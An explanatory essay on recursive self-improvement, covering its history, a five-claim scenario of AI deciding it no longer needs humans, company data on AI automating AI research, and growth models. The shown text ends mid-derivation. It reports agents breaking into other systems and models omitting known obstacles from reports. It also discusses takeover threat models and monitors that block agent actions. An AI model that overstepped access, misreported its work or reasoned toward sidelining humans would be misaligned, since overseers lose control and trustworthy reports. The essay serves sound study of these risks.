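# Recursive self-improvement and whether an AI would decide it still needs humans

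## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. People have worried and hoped about it since the mid-twentieth century because the loop might speed itself up, as better systems do better research and so produce the next systems sooner. A separate and older question is what becomes of people once machines can keep themselves going without human labour. Together, these ideas lead to a scenario in which AI systems use the loop to become far more capable than humans, turn out to have goals that differ from ours, conclude that they no longer need us, and act on that conclusion.

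### The loop and its names

Roughly, a cycle of recursive self-improvement (RSI) begins when researchers at an AI company use their present system to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. A better method raises *algorithmic efficiency*, so reaching a given level of capability takes less computation. The company uses that method and its available chips to train a *successor*, which may be a modified copy of the present system or an entirely new one. The successor is better at research, and it helps develop the next system. The length of one cycle is the *generation time*, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks other modellers have neglected. RSI is *full* when no step needs human work. A *bottleneck* is an input that is scarce and hard to replace, such as chips or the judgement of a few senior researchers. It can delay the whole cycle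 because adding more of everything else helps little.

Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Ord uses the term "very inclusively", for everything from cases where "humans are still doing almost all of the work" to cases where AI does all of it, and he includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Favaro and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, use it much more narrowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases their definition as a technology that has "fully automated the process of its own improvement". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) focuses more on what improves than on who does the work, and defines RSI as a system that "not only improves itself but improves its capacity to improve itself".

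*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a more detailed version of that last idea. In Zhang and colleagues' summary, a program may change its own code without getting better, as some computer viruses do. It may get better at a task within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. Or it may get better at improving itself, and only this counts as "strong" RSI. So two people can agree on the facts but disagree about whether RSI has begun, because they define it differently. The broad sense is more useful, provided that one states each time how much of the work the AI does.

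Cunningham and colleagues find the term so muddled that they mostly set it aside and define narrower ones:

- A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs today go back in as its inputs tomorrow. Almost every technology has some of this, and AI has had it for a long time.
- *R&D automatability* means that AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ the humans, because new methods spread slowly or because the law requires it.
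- *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips.
- An *intelligence explosion*, on their definition, takes AI capabilities to infinity in a finite time.

The last of these is stricter than ordinary usage. Most writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean rapidly accelerating but finite gains driven by the loop. Ord uses a separate name, *singular growth*, for a mathematical model in which capability reaches infinity at a finite date, and he is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality.

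### Good's explosion

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. He concluded that machines below a critical size can only make something simpler than themselves, but that above it the process can "become explosive", with each machine producing others that are more complex and can do more. He never managed to define complexity precisely, as Zhang and colleagues concede.

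The argument that nearly everyone now cites comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) already outlined the scenario. A good enough machine would design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Whether this led to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

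The famous version of this scenario is in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good writes that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and he concludes that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

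Most quotations stop there, but Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the rest of Good's sentence makes the claim conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd because Good relies on the machine itself to tell people how to control it, and that advice is worth having only if the machine is already willing to take orders.

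Good's reasoning is close to true by definition up to "could design even better machines". The doubtful word is "unquestionably". Cunningham and colleagues single it out because an AI could do all of the research and still produce no explosion, if each idea is harder to find than the last or if the loop runs into a bottleneck. Good also had to explain how anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no need to build a machine only as clever as a person, because producing human brains the usual way is less trouble. Good replied, presenting it as a guess, that if people could build such a machine at all, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

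Good put the chance of an ultraintelligent machine being built in the twentieth century at better than even, in a passage that the novelist Vernor Vinge quotes in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He was wrong about the date, and he later changed his mind about the outcome. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat got from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

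The name "recursive self-improvement" is newer than the idea. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularizing the name and plausibly coining it. In 2001 he was developing a theory of what he called *seed AI*, a program that can improve its own intelligence by changing its own design as well as by learning new facts. A seed AI can start out less capable than the machine in Good's story, which already surpasses every human. People have improved their tools for thousands of years, with each discovery helping with the next, but the brain that makes the discoveries has stayed much the same. A seed AI would be improving its equivalent of the brain. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought it possible that such systems would surpass the human level by an enormous margin, and very quickly by human standards.

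AI companies today mostly talk about a system that instead helps design and train its successor, and doesn't have to change its own files. Ord counts both as RSI. The difference matters because a system that builds a successor has no guarantee that the successor will share its goals.

### Machines that stop needing people

In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its author was Samuel Butler, who was then living in New Zealand. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that he got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived. His letter applies Darwin's ideas to clocks and steam engines. Butler wrote that we are "creating our own successors", and that in time man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

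Butler expected the machines to treat us kindly because they would depend on us, as we depend on the animals we look after. They would need us to feed them, repair them and above all make more of them, so without mankind they would be at least as badly off as we would be without any animals. This dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. Butler could hardly picture such organs, but he saw that people had every interest in developing them. In present-day terms, full RSI would supply one part of what he had in mind, the ability to design the next generation. The rest would require a *self-sufficient AI*, one that could maintain and extend its own hardware, power and supply chains without human labour.

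It is hard to tell how serious Butler was. The letter ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, but two years later he wrote another that described machines as beneficial extensions of the human body. He returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Turing knew the novel and mentioned it in Turing (1951), *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would probably soon leave our "feeble powers" behind. He concluded that people must expect the machines "to take control" sooner or later. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, lists the talk as an early statement that machines might take over soon after becoming intelligent. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019)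 quotes a calmer remark that Turing made the same year. Turing said that perhaps we could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even then we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) introduced a wide readership to the argument that people might become unable to turn machines off safely. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was troubled by a passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, then discovered that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people, had written it. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning". Kaczynski assumed that machines could do everything better than people. People would let the machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until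 nobody could follow the decisions that kept society running. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide". If people did keep control, Kaczynski argued, a tiny elite would hold it and would no longer need anyone else's work.

Joy took a third route from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and push the prices of all three beyond what people could pay. Moravec compared this to the fate of South America's marsupials, which northern mammals almost wiped out within a few thousand years of North and South America joining. He added that governments could use taxes to delay the process, "perhaps for a long while".

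In a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. The comparison is a fair warning about forecasts in general, but it doesn't refute any particular step in the scenario. None of Joy's sources describes a machine that evaluates people and judges them inadequate. In Kaczynski's account, people drift into dependence on machines or come under the control of other people, and in Moravec's they can no longer afford to live. The idea that an AI might decide whether it still needs humans also requires an account of the AI's goals.

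### Goals

An agent wants a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps with something else. If a woman is saving up for a train ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one. If a neighbour offers her a lift, she no longer wants the ticket. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that it might value people only as a means to its goals, and lose interest in them once it found another means.

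An AI is *misaligned* when its goals differ from what its developers or users intend. For example, a householder who wants clean flower beds might pay a gardener by the sack of weeds. The gardener comes to want full sacks, so he starts leaving the roots in to let the weeds grow back. He understands what the householder wants and bears no ill will.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that very different final goals call for the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, so one might predict some of what an AI would do without knowing its final goals.

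### The scenario as five claims

Written out, the scenario says this:

1. AI comes to do the work of building AI.
2. The loop speeds itself up, and capability rises far past the human level.
3. The resulting system has goals that differ from ours.
4. On those goals, people are worth less to the system than they cost or threaten.
5. The system is able to act on that.

Good argued for claims 1 and 2 as if they were a single claim, but they are separate. In a 2007 analysis of self-improving AI, J. Storrs Hall imagined that people build an AI exactly equal to themselves. That AI could then build another at the same level, but this would not mean that either the people or the AI could keep improving without limit.

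Claim 3 is logically independent of both. People could build an AI slowly, without help from other AIs, and still give it the wrong goals, while a very fast loop could pass on good goals. But the loop probably makes wrong goals more dangerous. Ord points out that a single unaligned AI in the loop could deliberately corrupt every later AI. Bigger jumps between models would also take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do.

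Claim 4 also does not follow from claim 3. An AI with goals slightly different from ours might still care about people for their own sake, or it might find them useful. It might find them useful even if it did everything better than they do, because of *comparative advantage*. A party has the comparative advantage in producing something if it gives up less of other output to produce it than the other party would. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because each hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. But people who can switch a system off threaten its plans, however useful they are.

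Claim 5 is only about power. The first four claims could all be true of a system on a computer that somebody then unplugs, as Turing hoped. Claim 5 does not strictly require claim 2, since the machines Kaczynski describes gain their hold on society slowly and with everybody's consent.

The scenario requires all five claims to be true, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. As an illustration, if the claims were independent and each had a probability of 0.8, the probability of all five would be $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. Links between the claims of the kind Ord describes would raise that result, but never above 0.8.

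An AI can "decide" something, in the sense used here, without being conscious. The philosopher John Searle raised the question of consciousness at the meeting with Kurzweil that first alarmed Joy. He objected that people could not become robots or fuse with them because the robots could not be conscious. Searle may be right about consciousness, but the five claims don't depend on it. A chess program decides to give up a bishop by comparing the positions that could follow and playing the move that scores best, and we can predict that move without knowing whether the program feels anything. An AI that decided it could do without people would be comparing plans in much the same way, some with people in them and some without.

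An AI could also kill everyone without malice. Yudkowsky mentions a stock example in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do it, killing all humans in the process. He presented the example as a sceptic's argument and thought it could be answered. He reasoned that everyone who hears the story can tell at once that the AI has done something terrible, and that an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might not need restrictions set in advance.

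## How much of the work of building AI does AI do now?

The first of the five claims, that AI comes to do the work of building AI, is already partly true. AI systems write most of the code at Anthropic. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, they also run experiments and track down faults, sometimes for hours at a stretch, but people still choose what to work on. Nearly all the evidence comes from these two companies, which measured themselves and often used their own models as judges, so it matters what each figure counts.

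### The stages of the work

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks, and for American jobs they rely on O\*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 occupations. Its closest entry to AI researcher includes the task of analysing problems "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything a researcher does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore wrote a more detailed list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

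The list has more than sixty tasks in six stages. People decide what to pursue and how to divide resources, design the experiment, and build the code and datasets for it. Then they run it, which for a large model means keeping a big cluster of chips working while training adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the data. They analyse the results, which includes testing what the new model can do, and share the findings with colleagues, who decide what to try next.

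OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents into these six stages. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself, and its output is measured in *tokens*, which are short chunks of text. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs in progress. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total, probably in part because of the choice of unit. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines, so planning would produce few tokens even if agents did all of it.

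### Code

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), which reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged, or accepted, into Anthropic's shared codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably a slight underestimate, since Anthropic can't trace every line back to Claude and some of the remaining lines came from automatic generators.

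The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company thinks this figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures only the amount of code. A programmer who spends a day finding the one line that crashes the system adds little to that amount, however useful the work is.

Quality is harder to measure. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by spring 2026, though staff don't all agree. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent clearly finished the task without needing correction.

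One of these tasks began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting after another until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, compared with the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

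OpenAI found that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. At the start of the year, the median researcher had used agents only modestly. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth a day. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, their total running time had been less than the total time people worked.

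eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of people they could replace, so it doesn't amount to three extra researchers for each human one. Even that interpretation may overstate the agents' work, because the figure measures running time. An agent that spends eight hours chasing the wrong bug adds a full workday to the total.

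### Experiments and training

Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which is a good small example of a working improvement loop. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the training run faster while the code still passes a set of checks. It rewrites part of the code, runs it, times it and tries again using what it learned. Nobody has to tell Claude which part of the code is slow or whether an idea worked, because the timings and checks show this in each round.

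In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

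This loop isn't recursive by itself, because Claude rewrote the training code for a different, smaller model, and that model doesn't rewrite anything. For the loop to become RSI, Anthropic would have to use the same skill on the code that trains Claude's successor. That code is bigger and each trial costs far more, but the work is similar in kind.

A second experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2026, gave the agents more freedom. Agents running on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with other agents working in parallel. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800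 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computation.

If the two people worked forty-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours. The agents' time cost $22.50 an hour, so a company could easily afford to give them that advantage. The more serious limitations are that the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, though the agents designed every experiment.

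In August 2026, people running experiments at OpenAI ran more of them per person than at any earlier time in data going back to January 2025. Researchers used agents more over that period, but they also had far more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the agents.

People still decide whether to train a large model and whether to stop. In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into other systems, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it also restricted where staff could run its new flagship model, Astra. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall, as researchers found other uses for the chips.

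### Checking the work

Faster coding means more code to check. Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck, and it now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public website.

Anthropic has automated most of the supervision of its agents too. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An online monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so it must have blocked over 20,000. Each week, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further review and passed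 about 50 of the most urgent, or about one in 2,000, to people.

These arrangements may work well, and no company could pay people to read everything that 30,000 agents do. But under them, people already do only a small part of the checking, even though they formally remain in charge of it.

### Choosing what to try

Research also requires what researchers call *taste*, a sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic looked for signs of taste in Claude by studying 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work done before the detour and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whose next step was better, the model's or the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of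 the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64% of the time.

The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments at which the human had chosen badly. In a footnote, the company describes a second set of 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time in that set. With success rates of about 64% on the first kind of moment and 20% on the second, a model would beat the researchers on more than half of all such decisions only if the researchers were going wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A model running its own project also wouldn't know which kind of moment it was in. The rise from 51% to 64% is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better taste than the people it works with.

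Records from ordinary use show a similar division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject.

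In an independent trial, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the authors were judging work that rivaled their own. However, they knew the questions intimately, which is an advantage over an automated judge.

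Favaro and Clark give two replies to the objection that taste is what counts. The first is that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. The second is that taste might turn out to be one more skill that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The first argument is stronger, but it supports a future in which a few people still direct a great deal of automated work, whereas full RSI requires that no step needs people.

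### How much of the whole

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to put a single number on all of this. Its R&D Automation Index applies a scale from Epoch AI's list, which runs from 0, where AI adds nothing to a task, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. The levels that matter most at present are in the upper half:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
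|---|---|---|
| 3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, "autonomous" | All of the task | Little or nothing |

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none of the work that Anthropic measured was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains that level 5 would require an AI to identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

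The jump from 1% to 26% in six months may make Claude's improvement look more abrupt than it was, because the figure is the share of work that reaches level 4. If many tasks were just short of that level in February, a modest, steady improvement would have brought them all up to it at about the same time. The figure could soon jump again, or barely move for a long time if the remaining tasks are much harder.

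The ratings are also imprecise. Epoch AI calls its own scoring "quite subjective", and Anthropic drew its evidence from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to have AI systems evaluate work that AI produced. A more fundamental problem, according to Epoch AI, is that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

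OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That sounds like a mixture of levels 3 and 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

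### How much faster the research goes

None of these figures measures how much sooner the next model arrives because of the present one, which is what matters most for the second claim. The closest is Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, so it left out work they took on only because it had become easy.

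Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. It notes that many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and that METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, has shown that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more sceptical in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. Redwood wanted Anthropic to say what it believed the real effect was and why, and argued that ideally a third party would survey or interview employees and managers.

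Even an accurate fourfold gain in each person's output would not make the whole process four times faster. Anthropic points to *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing. If a fraction $p$ of a job becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose AI speeds up 80% of the work of developing a model by a factor of ten. The job then takes $0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28$ of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. If AI made that 80% instantaneous, the speed-up would be only 5, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before. That 20% might be human review, or waiting for a training run to finish on a limited supply of chips. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time.

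By the same arithmetic, a laboratory that still needs people for a tenth of its work could be moving several times faster than it used to, so the last human task isn't the only one worth watching. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its models at the time posed limited danger from automated research. METR replied in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument failed to account for the possibility of "substantial AI R&D acceleration before its full automation".

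Outsiders can't yet tell whether that is happening. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. An intelligence explosion may therefore be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are the kind of disclosure CSET wanted more of, but they measure inputs and activity much better than progress.

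### OpenAI's November rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its scheme for rating dangerous capabilities, has a category for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that family of models in July 2026, placed all three below the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, one level below Critical, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as below High. OpenAI described Astra as its first "externally released" model at this level, so an unreleased model may have reached it earlier.

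The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the five tests behind the rating:

- In *Internal Research Debugging*, the model gets the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to find the cause.
- In *KernelGen 1P*, it writes a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing one, with the same output.
- In *NanoGPT*, it cuts the time needed to train a small language model to a given level of accuracy.
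- In *PostTrainBench Lite*, it improves an already-trained model at a particular task, within a fixed budget of time and computation.
- In *MLE-Bench Revised*, it trains a model on data from a machine-learning competition, and OpenAI ranks the predictions against reference solutions.

These five tasks are real parts of the work, and the third closely resembles Anthropic's speed-up test. But in each one, someone else has chosen the goal and can score the answer, and AI systems were already strongest at that kind of task. The tests can show that Astra is an excellent research engineer, but not whether it would know which experiment to run next.

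To thezvi, the NanoGPT result was a huge jump that shows how quickly a model can go from being little help at a task to being very helpful. He thinks the tests would not be enough alone but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. He also points to a finding elsewhere in the card that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A researcher who reads only the agent's summary may believe that an experiment went better than it did.

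### When might AI build its own successor?

OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that target in October 2025, along with a target of having an automated research intern by September 2026. The company says it met the intern target. The researcher would work under human supervision, so it would still fall short of full RSI. OpenAI writes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", and that it may slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough.

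Favaro and Clark extrapolate from METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best Claude model's horizon was about an hour and a half in early 2025 and 12 hours a year later. Favaro and Clark put the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in March 2026 would reach 40 hours, a working week, around October 2026 and 160 hours, about a working month, by the middle of 2027. They themselves forecast that in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks.

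That forecast has become hard to check because METR put Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. Long tasks also aren't necessarily open-ended, so an agent might work reliably for a month on a problem somebody else chose and still be unable to run a research programme.

In May 2026, Clark put the chance that an AI would build its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to *The Decoder*. These are one informed person's judgements, and Clark co-founded a company that is trying to automate much of this work. His estimates leave about a 40% chance that people will still be needed for some part of building AI at the start of 2029. According to the essay he wrote with Favaro, that could happen if research judgement does not improve with more data and computing power, or if the supply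 of chips and electricity falls short. They think such a stall is unlikely because no capability they can measure has begun to level off.

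## Under what conditions would the loop speed itself up?

Even with AI doing all the research, progress could slow down if each idea is harder to find than the last. The loop speeds itself up only if better systems add enough research labour to outweigh the extra difficulty. In the 1990s, economists worked out how to compare these two effects for human researchers, and several recent models of RSI start from their work.

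### A model of research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research drives growth. Its central equation, in the notation that Ord uses, is

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

$A$ is the level of technology, which for AI can mean algorithmic efficiency. $\dot{A}$ is its rate of change, or how much $A$ rises each month. $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

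The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) accounts for the effort lost as a research group grows. Two teams may unknowingly run the same experiment, and people in a large group spend more of their time coordinating. Doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress if $\lambda$ were 1, but would multiply it by only $2^{0.6} \approx 1.52$ if $\lambda$ were 0.6.

The exponent $\beta$ (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate, or proportional gain per month:

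$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ were zero, a team of fixed size would improve its technology, $A$, by the same percentage every month. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the growth rate of $A$ falls by 29% each time $A$ doubles, so each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Industries have met that need by hiring. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a company would need 78% more researchers after every doubling of $A$ just to keep $A$ growing at the same rate. No company could hire people that fast for long, but it might be able to add AI researchers by copying them.

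### AI as the research staff

Suppose AI does all of the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If the AI researchers become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The amount of labour is then the computing power $C$ multiplied by the efficiency, or $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

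Each gain in $A$ now adds researchers, an effect measured by $\lambda$, and makes the next idea harder to find, an effect measured by $\beta$. Together, these make the growth rate of $A$ proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $\beta$, the growth rate falls toward zero as $A$ rises. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If $\lambda$ is larger, the growth rate keeps rising even with no more chips or people, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

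Take $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$ again, so that the exponent is 1.1. Each time $A$ doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of $2^{0.1} \approx 1.07$, and the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If the first doubling takes 3 months, the second takes 2.8 and the third 2.6. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many of them add up to a finite total:

$$\frac{3}{1-2^{-0.1}} \approx 45 \text{ months}.$$

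On paper, $A$ reaches infinity after 45 months, so this is singular growth. If $\beta$ is 0.8 instead, the exponent is also 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and $A$ never reaches infinity. The table compares these cases with exponential growth, keeping $\lambda$ at 0.6 and the first doubling at three months.

| $\beta$ | Exponent | Each doubling takes | $A$ rises a thousandfold in | $A$ rises a millionfold in |
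|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 7% less time than the last | 22 months | 34 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | the same time | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 15% more time than the last | 5 years | 25 years |

A fairly small difference in $\beta$, which is hard to measure, determines whether a millionfold gain takes under three years or a generation. But even the loop that slows down gets its first thousandfold gain in five years. A loop can produce large gains without sustaining its own acceleration, provided its first few doublings are quick. Their speed also depends on how many chips the company has and how productive each AI researcher is, neither of which affects the exponent.

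Ord would call this a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion, because $A$ measures how efficiently the AI uses compute, not how well it thinks. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself smarter. The equation $L = CA$ also leaves out human researchers. Ord mentions that Davidson and Houlden (2025) instead modelled combined human and AI labour, with AI's share growing as it becomes more efficient.

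### Improvement comes in rounds

The 45-month date depends on every small efficiency gain feeding back into research immediately, but in practice most gains have to wait for the next successor. In August 2026, Ord found that singular growth is much harder to get in a model where improvement happens in rounds.

If every round of self-improvement takes the same time, capability can't become infinite by any date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount, however large. Singular growth, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time, therefore requires infinitely many rounds in that time, so the time per round has to shrink towards zero.

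A toy example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, from 1985, has this property. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, a version of *Moore's law*. Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the research that kept this going. Say the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run on chips that are twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total is

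$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

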